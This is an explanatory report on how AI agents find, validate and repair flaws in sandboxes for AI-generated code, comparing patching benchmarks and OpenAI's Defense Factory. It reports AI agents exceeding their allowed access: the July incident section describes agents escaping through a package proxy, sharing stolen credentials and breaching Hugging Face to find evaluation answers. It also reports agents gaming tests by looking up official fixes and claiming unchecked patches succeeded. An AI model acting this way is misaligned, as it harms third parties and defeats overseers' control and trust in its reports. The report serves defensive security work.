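CyberGym, a benchmark from the University of California, Berkeley, has a simple way to tell one flaw from another. It contains 1,507 known flaws from 188 open-source projects, all of which Google's fuzzing service OSS-Fuzz had originally found. The agent receives a short description of a flaw and the source code from before the fix, and must write an input that triggers the flaw. The benchmark then runs this input on the versions from just before and just after the fix, both with memory-error detection. The input counts as a success only if

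it crashes the vulnerable version **and** does not crash the fixed version.

If both versions crash, the input has probably triggered some other flaw, or the fix was incomplete. If neither crashes, it has shown nothing.

Testing an agent's input on the fixed version of the software, as well as the vulnerable one, helps prevent false successes. In tests by Wang and colleagues, 759 of the agents' inputs crashed the fixed version, and a grader with only the vulnerable version could have accepted many of them as successes. Of the 759 inputs, 35 also crashed the latest version, and manual analysis traced those crashes to nine or ten new flaws (the paper gives both numbers). The researchers also found 17 or 18 incomplete patches.

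Comparing the vulnerable version with a fixed one requires a fix, which does not exist for a zero-day. Cloudflare addresses this by requiring every confirmed finding to include a proposed patch. The comparison is then only as reliable as the patch, because a patch that switches off the whole feature will also stop the crash. A difference between the versions also doesn't show that an attacker can reach the faulty code in a real deployment.

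Another limit is the reliance on crashes. CyberGym covers mainly memory errors in C and C++ programs. A credential broker that sends a key to the wrong address does not crash, so a memory-error detector will not detect the flaw. The comparison still works for such flaws if the tester checks for another visible result instead of a crash.

The benchmark also shows why a finding should record exactly where the flaw is. GPT-4.1, an older OpenAI model, reproduced 9.4% of the flaws from a description alone, 13.1% when it also had a record of the functions involved in the crash, and 17.1% when it had the patch as well. These success rates are long out of date, but the extra information probably still helps newer models.

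### Duplicates, severity and human review

Two findings can name different files and still have the same cause. Comparing every pair is impractical, because the 13,841 findings in Cloudflare's pool make about 96 million pairs. Cloudflare's code therefore indexes findings by file, function, trust boundary and unusual words to give each one a short list of possible matches. An agent then decides whether a single fix would resolve several of the findings.

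Counting crashes or exploits would overstate the number of flaws. When Wang and colleagues told GPT-5 to search 431 projects for any flaw, it caused 56 crashes, from which they confirmed 22 distinct zero-days. OpenAI's kernel run produced 1,169 working root exploits for 948 distinct flaws. But if an agent merges two flaws in the same function into one finding, engineers may fix one and close the report on both.

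Rating severity requires knowing how the organisation uses the software. Cloudflare's "judgment" agent searches configuration files, internal documentation and issue trackers to determine whether an attacker could reach the flaw in production. It separates flaws that are exploitable now from those that are real but dormant. A later change to a firewall rule can make the rating wrong, so dormant flaws need to be checked again after such changes.

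Severity ratings also depend on the instructions an agent receives. OpenAI found that its agents' early labels were too broad and varied with the prompt. It began tracking versions of the prompt and rating guide, and recording what human reviewers would have decided and why. For Codex Security, OpenAI reports that findings with exaggerated severity fell by more than 90% and the false positive rate fell by more than 50%, but it doesn't give the starting rates. A 90% reduction would leave 5% of findings overrated if 50% were overrated before, but 1% if 10% were.

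People make the final decision in the most serious cases. At Okta, only humans triaged findings that might receive a CVE. In OpenAI's kernel project, security researchers review every exploit, patch and severity rating before anything goes to the maintainers. Reviewers can supply facts that aren't in the code, such as a plan to retire a service next month.

Okta also recorded every agent session. A reviewer could reload a session at a chosen step, see what the agent had done and redirect it. Several reports that were false as written led experts to real flaws, so rejected findings are worth keeping. The work took Okta's engineers many weeks, so human review is better done last, after faster checks have removed most of the false reports.

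### OpenAI's Defense Factory

OpenAI built its Defense Factory out of an emergency security effort that involved more than 250 people and covered more than 100 service areas. OpenAI published several self-reported results but did not say how many findings they were based on.

| Measure | Result | What OpenAI leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Duplicates | 37% of findings | How many findings there were |
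| Reproduced at runtime | 19.5% of findings | Whether duplicates and tests that could not run count |
| False positives after dynamic validation | 0.81% | What the percentage is a share of, and who checked |
| Ownership assignments accepted | 90.6% | How many assignments there were |

Out of 1,000 findings, the agents would have reproduced 195 if the 19.5% refers to all of them, or about 123 if it refers only to the 630 left after removing duplicates. Either way, the share is far below the 74.7% in the kernel search. One likely reason is that the pool combined agents' findings with existing vulnerability reports. Another is that a company's internal services are harder to set up for testing than a kernel in a virtual machine. OpenAI says setting up test environments limited how much it could validate, so it began with selected services it could run repeatedly.

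The 0.81% could also mean two things. It may be the share of the 195 confirmed findings that later proved false, which would be one or two. But in statistics, a false-positive rate is the share of false findings that pass the test. If about 800 of the 1,000 findings were false, six or seven would have passed, or roughly 3% of the confirmed ones. Either result would be good, but neither measures how many real flaws the validation missed, and missing a real flaw is the more dangerous error for a sandbox.

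Agents used service records to send each issue to the team responsible, and people handled the unclear cases. Correct assignment saves time, but it doesn't confirm that a bug is real, because a team can accept responsibility for a false report.

OpenAI announced a technical post about the Defense Factory that could answer some of these questions. The closest public account appears to be that of the kernel search, which gives counts but covers a different project. Results from outside OpenAI may follow, since the company now offers a preview of Defense Factory as a product, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s Daybreak brings AI agents to security testing and vulnerability fixes* (2026). OpenAI's *Defense Factory playbook* advises customers to measure whether validation removes noise and gives engineers findings they can trust.

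### How two checks combine

A check with a low error rate can still let through many false findings if most of the findings it receives are false. Suppose agents report 1,000 findings, of which 100 are real. A check that passes 95% of real findings and 5% of false ones would pass 95 real findings and 45 false ones, so nearly a third of the findings that pass would be false.

Now suppose the team adds another check with the same error rates, and the mistakes of the two checks are independent. It passes 95% of the 95 real findings, or about 90, and 5% of the 45 false ones, or about 2. In terms of odds, each independent check multiplies the ratio of real to false findings by 0.95 ÷ 0.05 = 19:

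100 : 900 → 95 : 45 → about 90 : 2

The calculation fails if both checks make the same mistake. For example, 20 of the 45 false findings might have passed because the validator wrongly assumed that sandboxed code runs as root. If the added check makes the same assumption, it would pass all 20, plus about one of the other 25.

| Checks | Real findings left | False findings left | Share that is real |
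|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 900 | 10% |
| One | 95 | 45 | 68% |
| Two, independent | 90 | 2 | 98% |
| Two, with a blind spot covering 20 false findings | 90 | 21 | 81% |
| Two that make exactly the same mistakes | 95 | 45 | 68% |

A blind spot can also hide real flaws. If both checks rely on the false assumption that a firewall protects a service, they will reject every finding that depends on reaching that service. The team would see fewer findings and might conclude that the sandbox had become safer.

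Cloudflare uses one model to find flaws and another to judge them, so that the two are less likely to make the same mistakes. Using a different model helps less if both receive the same wrong information, such as an error in the architecture document. Reproducing the bug is a more independent check because the result depends on what the software does. Reproduction can also go wrong, mostly through errors in the test setup, but an agent that only reads code is unlikely to make the same errors.

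Even independent checks discard some real flaws. In the example, two checks discard about 10 of the 100 real flaws, and each further check would discard more. A team protecting a sandbox might therefore try to reproduce a finding that describes a complete escape even if it failed one check. OpenAI's process keeps disproven and inconclusive results with the finding, so somebody can reopen it when new evidence appears.

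### Reproducing a flaw in a sandbox

The tester has to reproduce the bug from inside the sandbox, with exactly the access that generated code has there. The tester should record the user account, the system-call filter, the network rules, and any files and credentials the code can read. If the test runs as root but the product gives generated code an ordinary account, a finding may look like an escape when it is not one.

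An operator who wants to know whether a particular flaw threatens a sandbox has to test it in that sandbox. OpenAI's agents found kernel flaws by attacking a standard desktop system from an ordinary user account, and a container's system-call filter might block some of the same attacks. Help Net Security reports that OpenAI also ran the pipeline on an adapted version of kernelCTF, Google's test of a hardened kernel with fewer exposed features, and the agents still produced 21 root exploits. The main run produced 948, but OpenAI spent $1.2 million on it and only about $33,000 on the kernelCTF run. Each exploit cost about $1,280 in the main run and $1,570 in the kernelCTF run, so the lower count is weak evidence that hardening stopped most attacks.

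The test also needs a clear sign that something crossed the boundary. For a file escape, the tester can put a random secret on the host and check whether the sandboxed program obtains it. For a network escape, a test server outside the sandbox can record any connection that the sandbox should have blocked. For the flaw in Docker's credential broker, the sign would be a dummy key arriving at an address the developer never approved. The CyberGym comparison then works without a crash, because the key should reach that address with a version from before the fix and stay on the host with version 0.55.0.

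When nothing crosses the boundary, the tester has to determine whether the attack failed or the test was faulty. For example, in a test of the Docker flaw that let sandboxed code write to a read-only folder, every write will fail if nobody attached the folder to the sandbox, and an agent might report that the restriction works. To prevent this, the tester first runs a control test to confirm that the sandbox can read a known file in the folder, and that writing succeeds when the folder is attached as writable.

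| Control test | Proof of concept | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Works | Crosses the boundary | Confirmed for this version and configuration |
| Works | Does not cross | Did not reproduce |
| Fails | Does not cross | The test could not run |
| Fails | Crosses the boundary | Repair the test setup and repeat |

OpenAI had to fix missing dependencies and configuration differences before it could make this distinction reliably. Cloudflare's agents can request missing tools or test environments through a "wishlist", and the harness repeats the task once a person supplies them. The agents wrote to the list 25,472 times across 128 repositories. One agent needed a virtual machine running the FreeBSD operating system to confirm its proof of concept. Without such a list, a team can easily record a missing machine as a failed reproduction.

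Some flaws also take many attempts to reproduce. If a race condition succeeds on average once in 1,000 tries, a team needs about 3,000 independent tries for a 95% chance of seeing it. A report that a bug did not reproduce should therefore state the number of attempts.

Security teams must also reproduce the bug on an isolated host with no real credentials and no route to the internet or the company's network. OpenAI creates a new environment for every validation run and deletes it afterwards, which also stops one test from affecting the next.

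An outer virtual machine may not be enough for testing flaws in a kernel or virtual machine monitor, given the escapes in the Trail of Bits test. A separate physical machine is safer, with a different device enforcing its network rules.

The tester should also take care with supporting services such as the package proxy, attacking a copy that has the same version and settings as production but no internet connection. A test server can simulate the internet. The tester should send the logs to another machine, because an agent that controls the host can change any record on it.

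## How do agents repair a sandbox, and when is a repair complete?

Once a team has confirmed a flaw, an agent can often write a patch for it in minutes. Finding out whether the patch is right takes longer. A repair to a sandbox is complete when four things are true:

- The proof of concept no longer works.
- The software's normal functions still work.
- The cause is gone, so variations on the attack fail as well.
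- The fix is running on every machine.

Many published success rates for AI-written patches come from scripts that check whether the proof-of-concept exploit still works and whether the software's normal functions do. These rates are weak evidence that the patches removed the underlying flaws, and they don't show whether anyone has deployed the patches.

### How an agent writes a patch

The agent normally receives the source code, the proof of concept and a log of the crash. It reproduces the flaw, traces the crash back to the faulty code, and edits it. The harness then rebuilds the program, replays the proof of concept and runs the project's tests. If any of these steps fails, the harness returns the error output and the agent tries again. *Patching Vulnerabilities with Coding Agents in 2026* (Team Atlanta, Georgia Tech, 2026) gave each agent up to three attempts per flaw.

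Agents do better when they can see the code that the faulty function depends on. In an earlier experiment, Team Atlanta ran an agent 20 times on a flaw in the web server nginx, and only 5 of the patches compiled. After the researchers supplied two missing type definitions, 18 of 20 compiled.

The harness should decide whether a patch has passed, because the agent may be wrong about its own work. *CyberGym-E2E* (Shi, Rheem and colleagues, 2026) examined 200 runs of a Claude agent and found cases where the agent claimed its patch was successful without checking it. The paper's harness also stops agents from editing the test files.

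Codex agents wrote all the patches in OpenAI's recent security sprint and tested them against running services. A person reviews each patch before deployment. The process then calls for a test of the deployed fix, and the issue stays open if the test fails or is inconclusive.

Many sandbox flaws need a change to a setting or firewall rule instead of new code, but the same four conditions apply. The test has to recreate the situation in which the flaw appeared. For example, one flaw in Docker Sandboxes made a network block disappear after a restart, so a test that never restarts the sandbox would pass with or without the fix.

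### Patches that stop the attack but leave the cause

Docker's credential broker sent API keys to whatever address an updated kit named. An agent could make the broker block only the address used in the proof of concept. That would keep the dummy key on the host and leave every approved destination working, but an attacker could use a different address. Docker's fix removes the cause by sending keys only to destinations the developer approved.

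Models sometimes write patches that can block a proof of concept without fixing the underlying flaw. 1Password's *How information quality impacts LLMs' ability to patch complex, novel vulnerabilities* (2026) describes a flaw in Spring AI, a framework for building AI applications, that passed user input to an unsafe expression evaluator, which executes text as code. Both models in the study often neutralised selected characters in the input, but other inputs may still reach the evaluator. A correct fix replaces the evaluator with a restricted one.

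To measure how common such patches are, somebody has to read them. Team Atlanta tried ten combinations of coding agent and model on 63 crashes from DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge, all based on flaws that the organisers had planted, and reviewed the resulting 630 patches by hand. Depending on the combination, roughly 20% to 40% of the patches that passed every automated check were wrong. There were 145 of these, and some had more than one fault:

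| Fault | Patches |
|---|---|
| Changed or broke normal functions | 55 |
| Treated the symptom and left the cause | 38 |
| Added a check that was too weak or incomplete | 28 |
| Used the wrong function or data type | 15 |
| Chose the wrong kind of protection | 15 |
| Reviewers disagreed | 4 |

A typical fix that treated only the symptom enlarged a memory buffer instead of correcting the miscalculation that overran it. In a task based on the network analyser Wireshark, many agents kept relying on a length taken from the packet, which the attacker controlled. The same mistake in a virtual machine monitor would be trusting a length supplied by the guest.

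A project's existing tests can also miss functions that a patch breaks. *On the Reliability of LLM-Based Vulnerability Patching Benchmarks* (Le, Shi and Xing, 2026) gives an example from the programming language PHP. Its range function, which lists the values between two endpoints, crashed on certain mixed types of input. A patch that rejects all mixed types stops the crash and passes all the older tests, but it also rejects combinations that PHP is supposed to accept. The PHP developers' patch stops the crash and keeps those combinations working.

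At Team Atlanta's best rate, about one in five patches that pass every check before review is wrong. If the errors were independent, a team that applied ten of these patches without further review would have about an 11% chance (0.8¹⁰) that all ten were right.

### What patching benchmarks count as success

Early patching benchmarks were small. BountyBench, from May 2025, covered finding, exploiting and patching flaws, but it had only 40 tasks from 25 projects because people prepared every task by hand. Meta (2025) released AutoPatchBench a month earlier, with 136 tasks based on C and C++ flaws found by fuzzers. It checks a patch by fuzzing the patched program again and comparing the program's internal behaviour with that of the officially fixed version. Shi and colleagues point out that this comparison can reject a correct patch that works differently and accept a wrong one that looks similar.

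The CyberGym-E2E benchmark has 920 known flaws from 139 projects. In its patch-only setting, the agent receives a working proof of concept and the crash log, and has a limit of $10 and 90 minutes. GPT-5.4 succeeded on 87.1% of the tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 on 84.1% and Gemini 3.1 Pro on 83.0%.

When the agents had to find a flaw themselves before patching it, the rates fell to 65.9%, 37.9% and 43.8%. Most of those failures came before patching. GPT-5.4 triggered a crash in 67.9% of its runs, and about 97% of those runs ended with a patch that passed. The flaws an agent can find may be easier to fix, so 97% is probably too high an estimate of its patching ability.

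A patch succeeds in this benchmark if the crash stops and the project's existing tests still pass. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that a small fraction of the successful patches were shallow, adding a check where the program crashed without fixing the underlying defect. They advise treating agents' patches as candidates for review. The official fixes are mostly small, with a median of seven changed lines in one file, and all the flaws are memory errors in C and C++ programs, so the results don't transfer directly to a credential broker or a firewall rule.

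Le and colleagues added a stricter check in their October 2026 study of 112 historical bugs in C, C++, Go and Rust projects. When developers fix a bug, they often write new tests that record how the corrected code should behave. The researchers took these tests from the official fixes and kept them hidden from the agents. Each patch then had to go through four checks:

1. The program builds.
2. The proof of concept fails ten times in a row, in case the flaw appears only sometimes.
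3. The tests from before the fix pass.
4. The developers' new tests pass as well.

Claude Opus 4.7's patches stopped the proof of concept in 90.2% of cases but passed the developers' tests in only 60.7%. Of the 101 patches that stopped the proof of concept, 33 failed the developers' tests. The older tests made little difference, since 94.6% of the patches passed them. Claude Sonnet 4.0, an older model, scored lower on both measures, with 77.7% on the proof of concept and 43.8% on the developers' tests.

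The 60.7% figure may underestimate the share of correct patches. A developer's test can be so narrow that it rejects a legitimate fix, and Shi and colleagues found many correct patches that fixed the cause in a different place from the official patch. But the PHP example shows that rejected legitimate fixes don't explain the whole gap.

Scores also depend on how much help the agent gets. For the Go bugs, showing Claude Sonnet 4.0 a readable proof of concept raised its success at stopping the attack from 69.4% to 95.2%, but its score on the developers' tests rose only from 41.9% to 48.4%. Much of the improvement was in blocking that particular proof of concept.

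Le and colleagues describe agents that found the official fix, or an earlier one with the same change, instead of writing their own. They found these fixes through a web search, in the project's Git history, and in a folder of evaluation data that one agent could read because it ran as root. The last case resulted from a sandbox misconfiguration in the researchers' own harness. None of the 13 existing benchmarks and datasets the researchers surveyed blocked internet access at the network level.

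### Six complex flaws

1Password, which makes a password manager, published the least favourable results. Its researchers chose six recently disclosed flaws whose fixes required changes in several files, functions or code paths. These included Copy Fail, the Linux kernel flaw that threatens containers, and a memory error in Chrome. The researchers had Claude Opus 4.8 and ChatGPT 5.5 write 6,480 patches, varying the tools and the information in the prompts. Some prompts deliberately gave the wrong cause or direction for a fix. They excluded 400 attempts in which a model appeared to have looked up the official patch, and graded the other 6,080.

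| Result | Share of patches |
|---|---|
| Fixed the flaw with no harmful side effects | 26.0% |
| Fixed the flaw but wrongly changed other behaviour | 20.1% |
| Left the flaw, added a new one, or both | 53.9% |

The researchers had expected a clean-fix rate above 67%. The rate was 31% when agents had correct information about the flaw and its fix, and 15% when the information was wrong. A false finding from an earlier stage can therefore harm the repair, because an agent given the wrong cause will often patch the wrong thing.

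More than a third of the patches that fixed the flaw were fragile, meaning they blocked the path to the dangerous code without removing that code. 1Password's research page, *Off-by-1 Labs*, reports that 17% of all patches fixed the flaw robustly.

An attempt cost $2.11 with ChatGPT and $2.81 with Claude. At the average rate of 26%, four attempts would produce about one clean patch for roughly $8 to $11, but a person would still have to identify it. 1Password did not include that work in the cost.

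There are good reasons to doubt the exact percentages. In the underlying research paper, the models under test graded the patches, including their own, and their grades agreed with the researchers' review only 65.9% of the time. flyingpenguin's *Disinformation Pushed by 1Password* (2026), a blog post very hostile to the company, draws attention to these grading methods.

For Copy Fail, the answer key was the kernel maintainers' first fix, which contained an off-by-one error that they corrected in the next commit. According to flyingpenguin, 248 of the 783 graded Copy Fail patches repeated the error, and the graders caught only 24 of them. Many of the Chrome patches moved the memory error to another part of the code, and the graders accepted some of these as clean.

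Both mistakes made the patches look better than they were, so the real clean-fix rate could be below 26%. But the graders disagreed with human reviewers a third of the time, so they probably also rejected some good patches. The study is poor evidence that agents patch worse than people do, because it had no comparison group of human developers and the maintainers' own first fix for Copy Fail was defective.

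The studies differ so much mainly because they tested different flaws and defined success differently:

| Study | Flaws | Requirement for success | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shi and colleagues | 920 memory errors | The crash stops and existing tests pass | 83.0–87.1% |
| Le and colleagues, Opus 4.7 | 112 bugs in four languages | The developers' new tests also pass | 60.7% |
| Team Atlanta | 63 planted flaws | Automated checks pass and human reviewers judge the patch correct | About 57–71% |
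| 1Password | 6 complex flaws | The models' grading finds a complete fix with no harmful side effects | 26.0% |

The lower rates are more relevant to a flaw that spans several parts of an execution environment, while the higher rates may better fit a single bad calculation in an emulated device.

Better checks can narrow the gap. Team Atlanta had a model compare several patches that passed the automated tests and choose the best. This method matched or beat the best individual agent, and three candidate patches were usually enough. Anthropic, replying to 1Password, said that checks should depend on running the software rather than inspecting the code, with experts as the final reviewers. For a sandbox, this could mean giving a separate agent the patched version and the security invariant, and having it look for another way to break the invariant.

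### What OpenAI's rollback rate measures

OpenAI reports a "rolled-back fix rate" of 0.53% for its Defense Factory, which presumably means that teams withdrew about 5 of every 1,000 fixes after applying them. The company does not define the rate or give the total number of fixes.

The 0.53% rollback rate isn't comparable to 1Password's 53.9%, because the two figures measure different things. Engineers normally roll back a change because it visibly broke something, such as a login page or a build. A fix that blocks one attack but leaves the cause in place breaks nothing, so engineers have no reason to roll it back. The rollback rate could still be 0.53% if 200 of the 1,000 fixes had this fault.

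The two figures also come from different stages of the work. 1Password graded raw patches, while OpenAI's agents tested their patches against running services and people reviewed them before deployment. OpenAI also fixed its own systems, where a typical flaw may be much simpler than Copy Fail. The low rollback rate is decent evidence that the fixes rarely disrupted normal work, but it doesn't show whether they removed the flaws. OpenAI would have to attack the deployed fixes again and report how many failed.

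### The package proxy that OpenAI repaired

OpenAI's July incident shows how a patch can stop a known attack without securing the sandbox. According to OpenAI's technical report, the package proxy in its research environment was JFrog's Artifactory, which OpenAI hosted itself. Many sandboxes shared the same login details for it.

Agents had been misusing the proxy since the spring. On May 26, they reached the internet through server-side request forgery, a class of flaw that lets an attacker make a server send requests for the attacker. A team at OpenAI saw some of the forbidden access around that time.

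On June 26, agents in the ExploitGym evaluation exploited a previously unknown flaw in how the proxy validated access tokens. This gave them administrator access, and they later ran their own commands on the proxy. A monitoring alert the next day led responders to the evaluation, but on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop it.

The agents used the proxy so heavily that it went down late on July 4. On July 5, responders discovered that someone had gained administrator access and took the proxy offline. A rebuilt version went online at 01:16 UTC on July 6. OpenAI had blocked the route to the token flaw, removed the shared login details from new sandboxes and restricted the types of request that agents could make. It also reported the flaw to JFrog.

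At first the repair seemed to work. Around midday on July 6, three attempts to reach outside addresses through the rebuilt proxy failed. Cybersecurity evaluations resumed on July 7.

At 00:06 UTC on July 8, less than 47 hours after the rebuilt proxy went online, agents reached the public internet again. OpenAI attributes the escape to a separate flaw in the proxy, also previously unknown. The next day, an agent that had gained root on the virtual machine around its sandbox tried to connect to the internet directly. OpenAI's network controls blocked the connection, so the agent went through the proxy instead.

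On July 10, an agent found 14 exposed user credentials for Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, and shared them with other agents. The breach of Hugging Face's production systems lasted from July 11 to July 13. Agents ran code on 41 of its production workers and downloaded four private code repositories. They were looking for the answers to their evaluation tasks.

The July 6 patch had some effect. On July 9, agents obtained ordinary access tokens from the rebuilt proxy but failed to turn them into administrator access. They did not regain administrator access until July 13, when they exploited unsafe deserialization, a flaw in which a program rebuilds objects from untrusted data without checking it first.

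OpenAI needed to keep every sandbox from reaching the internet except through approved controls, a much broader requirement than removing one token flaw. As long as the proxy had its own internet connection and untrusted code could send it requests, meeting that requirement depended on the proxy having no exploitable flaws.

One patch can add little protection when a proxy has several unknown flaws. If a proxy has five flaws that would each let agents out of the sandbox, and the agents have an independent 30% chance of finding each one in a week, their chance of getting out that week is 1 − 0.7⁵, or 83%. Fixing one flaw lowers it to 1 − 0.7⁴, or 76%. Cutting the proxy's internet connection blocks all five routes.

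The investigation had also been too narrow. The responders had concentrated on the administrator access, although agents had been reaching the internet through request forgery for weeks. OpenAI says its incident response leaders did not yet understand why the agents' message board mattered. An agent can help search for related flaws after an intrusion, but it needs a full account of what the attackers did, not only the last action that set off an alarm.

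### Redesigning instead of patching

On July 20, OpenAI linked its agents to the Hugging Face breach and began to change the environment. It blocked the sandboxes' access to Artifactory, then removed Artifactory from the environment. It also required a microVM for every workload and at first denied all outgoing connections.

The longer-term design that OpenAI described in August assumes that an attacker may take over any single sandbox, service or machine. It requires high-risk code to run in virtual machines, with separate network restrictions at the sandbox and across the cluster of machines. OpenAI also planned to isolate, restrict or replace any supporting service that sandboxes could still reach.

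| | Rebuilt proxy, July 6 | Redesign |
|---|---|---|
| Package proxy | Stays, with one flaw blocked and fewer permissions | Removed |
| Internet access for high-risk code | Possible through a flaw in the proxy | No direct or indirect route, apart from a restricted cache for specific work |
| Network controls | Agents could go around them through the proxy | Two separate layers, which a compromised service should not be able to change |
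| Effect of one unknown flaw | Agents reach the internet | Agents should still face another barrier |

A redesign may remove a normal function because nobody can make it safe enough, whereas a patch is usually meant to keep everything working. Some of OpenAI's research needed web pages or software packages, so the old environment had connections to reach them. Under the new rules, high-risk workloads can use only a cached service, and only for specific workflows.

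A redesign can also have flaws, as OpenAI's DNS misconfiguration in September and its red-team exercise in October showed. Two network layers protect much less if the same mistake opens both, such as an error in a script that configures them.

A patch is usually enough when the flaw affects one component and another barrier still protects the invariant. If a single flaw in a service can break the invariant, the operator should consider removing the service or its outside connection, even if a good patch exists. Two flaws of the same class in that service would strengthen the case for removal.

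### What slows sandbox repairs

An operator often can't repair the faulty component alone. An agent can patch an open-source virtual machine monitor within minutes, but the operator then has to maintain a private version until the project accepts the change. With a closed-source product, the operator usually has to wait for the vendor's patch and until then can only block features or disconnect the product. OpenAI worked with JFrog to reproduce the Artifactory flaws and check the patches.

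Even when a fix exists, the host may not have it. On July 19, agents became root on one of OpenAI's machines through a Linux kernel flaw that was already public. A kernel update normally takes effect only after a restart, which stops every sandbox on the host unless the operator can move them. Some kernels can apply certain fixes, but not all, without a restart.

Long-running sandboxes cause a similar delay. A microVM keeps the guest kernel it started with, and a running program keeps the library version it loaded, so updating the template protects only new sandboxes. If an operator limits every sandbox to 24 hours, the last old one will be gone a day after the new template is in use. Without a limit, an agent working on a long task could keep a vulnerable sandbox running for weeks.

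A flaw can return after the old sandboxes are gone, because any saved or branched copy may still contain the old software. Operators therefore need a list of all images and snapshots so they can rebuild or delete the vulnerable ones.

An attacker may also have altered an image. On July 9, an agent placed its own image in the proxy's cache under the name of a trusted one. OpenAI found no evidence that any sandbox had run it, but patching the flaw would not have removed the image from the cache.

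A patch also doesn't invalidate stolen keys. The agents that took over the proxy on July 13 stole the key it used to sign administrator tokens. Six days later, agents running a different model found the key material in readable parts of the cache and used it to regain administrator access without exploiting the original flaw again. A repair after an intrusion has to replace every secret that the attacker could have read.

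Developers may merge a patch into the source code long before it reaches every machine. OpenAI's follow-up checks found this gap in its own fleet. Once a patch is public, attackers can use it to build exploits for machines that don't have it yet. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview 18 recent Firefox security patches, and the model built working exploits for 8 of the flaws by itself. It also built 8 complete attacks from 21 Windows kernel patches, without the source code.

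A repair is incomplete while untrusted code can still run on hosts that lack the fix. If a share *u* of the hosts lacks the fix and an operator starts *k* sandboxes on hosts chosen at random, the chance that at least one lands on a vulnerable host is 1 − (1 − *u*)ᵏ. With 99% of the hosts updated and 500 sandboxes, that chance is 99.3%. An operator who can't update the remaining hosts quickly should stop placing untrusted code on them.

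A version check on each host can find most missing updates, but it can't detect a setting that disables the fix. The operator should therefore also replay the proof of concept in an isolated copy of each production configuration, including sandboxes restored from old snapshots. OpenAI has expanded its checks of deployed fixes and adds a comment to an issue when a check confirms the fix. It had not yet let the system reopen issues automatically, because a failed check might only mean the deployment was unfinished.

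## Do these tools help defenders more than attackers?

Attackers and defenders do the same work until they confirm a flaw. They search for weaknesses and need a proof of concept to learn whether a finding is real. The defender then writes a patch, while the attacker uses the flaw or sells it. The tools are therefore dual-use, meaning they can serve both defence and attack. Daybreak Red Team, an OpenAI product for testing web applications, explores possible attack paths, confirms the flaws and later checks whether a patch blocks the exploit. Help Net Security reports that isolated environments and a review step control which applications its agents can reach. Most of this process would be an attack without those limits and the owner's permission.

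Sandboxes for AI code have unusual attackers. A customer may rent a sandbox in order to attack its host. A prompt injection may take over an honest customer's agent. The model may also look for a way out on its own, as OpenAI's models did in July 2026. All of these attackers start inside the sandbox, so they could use a list of its unfixed flaws to get out.

### The defender's window

OpenAI argues that defenders have a temporary head start, which it calls the "defender's window". According to OpenAI, defenders can give agents direct access to their own code. They can also use frontier models before attackers get equally capable open-weight models, whose weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) anyone can download. The argument also needs defenders to finish their repairs before the head start ends. For any one flaw, that means:

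time to find + time to confirm + time to fix + time to deploy < attackers' lag

A defender who misses this deadline may still benefit from the tools, but cannot count on benefiting more than an attacker does.

### Do defenders have better access to the code?

An operator's main advantage over an attacker is knowing how the parts of its sandbox fit together. It can read its own network rules, start-up scripts and credential broker, which an outsider usually can't. But much of a sandbox is open-source software such as Linux, runc, QEMU or Firecracker, which an attacker can read just as easily. For a closed-source component, such as a commercial package proxy, the operator may have no more access to the code than the attacker does.

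Hiding the code gives limited protection. OpenAI (2026) concluded from the July incident that advanced models can find and exploit new attack paths in real systems without the source code. Defenders can use the same ability. OpenAI reports in *Strengthening NATO and allied cyber defenses with AI* that Poland's national response team, CERT Polska, used OpenAI's models to help find six flaws in RouterOS, a closed-source operating system for routers. The manufacturer released fixes.

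Source code still saves an agent time, so access to it is an advantage, but a smaller one than OpenAI's argument suggests. An AI developer can also lose this advantage if its models help maintain the sandboxes that will later contain them, because those models can read the code too.

### Do defenders get stronger models first?

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on April 7, 2026, with restricted access. In August the Chinese company Zhipu AI (Z.ai abroad) released GLM-5.3 with open weights. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, an analysis for Anthropic, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) judged that GLM-5.3, like Mythos Preview, can build complete exploits without human help. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation had already rated GLM-5.3 the most capable open-weight model for cyber work.

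On ExploitBench, GLM-5.3 built complete exploits in 50 of 410 attempts (12%) and Mythos Preview in 56 (14%), according to *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* (Kumari, 2026). A gap that small could easily be chance. On a set of 100 harder tasks, GLM-5.3 solved four, while Claude Opus 4.6 and the previous GLM model solved none. A smaller version, GLM-5.3-Flash, combined two known flaws in Chrome into a working exploit. This took eight hours of model time and 20 minutes of human attention, and cost $20.40.

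In this case, attackers lagged by four or five months, counting from Anthropic's announcement. The technical gap was longer because Anthropic had the model before announcing it. This estimate comes from one pair of models, compared mostly on browser exploits, and GLM-5.3 may be further behind at escaping a virtual machine. By September, OpenAI was reporting a perfect ExploitBench score for GPT-6 Astra, so the leading models had improved again.

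But only defenders with access to the frontier models have this head start. Other defenders have public models that refuse some security work. An attacker can run an open-weight model and remove its safeguards, and Fasano and colleagues found that GLM-5.3's safeguards were already weak. A defender without special access may therefore be behind the attacker, although Fasano and colleagues acknowledge that such a defender can also use GLM-5.3.

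For an AI developer testing its own models, there may be no lag. One of the models in the July incident was an unreleased prototype that OpenAI described as more capable than GPT-5.6 Sol. No defender outside OpenAI had it, and it was already running inside the sandbox. The developer can get a head start only by testing the sandbox with each new model before giving that model ordinary work.

### Can defenders deploy fixes in time?

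The claim that these tools help defenders more than attackers is the weakest part of the argument. The largest public test is Project Glasswing, in which Anthropic and selected partners use Mythos Preview and related models to find flaws in important software. In its May 2026 project update, Anthropic estimated that it had reported 530 high- or critical-severity flaws to open-source maintainers, who had patched 75 of them, or 14%.

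Anthropic gave three reasons for the low number. Most reports were still within the 90 days that maintainers had to respond. The count was probably too low because some maintainers had fixed flaws without announcing it. Maintainers already had more reports than they could handle, and some had asked Anthropic to slow down.

Anthropic's November 2 figures cover flaws of every severity, so they do not directly update the 14%:

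| Stage | Findings |
|---|---|
| Candidates | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed by those firms | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers | 5,087 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 |
| Patched | 629 |

Maintainers had patched about 12% of the reported findings, which include 3,225 that Anthropic sent them directly without the outside check. A finding counts as patched once the source code is fixed, even if the machines running it haven't been updated.

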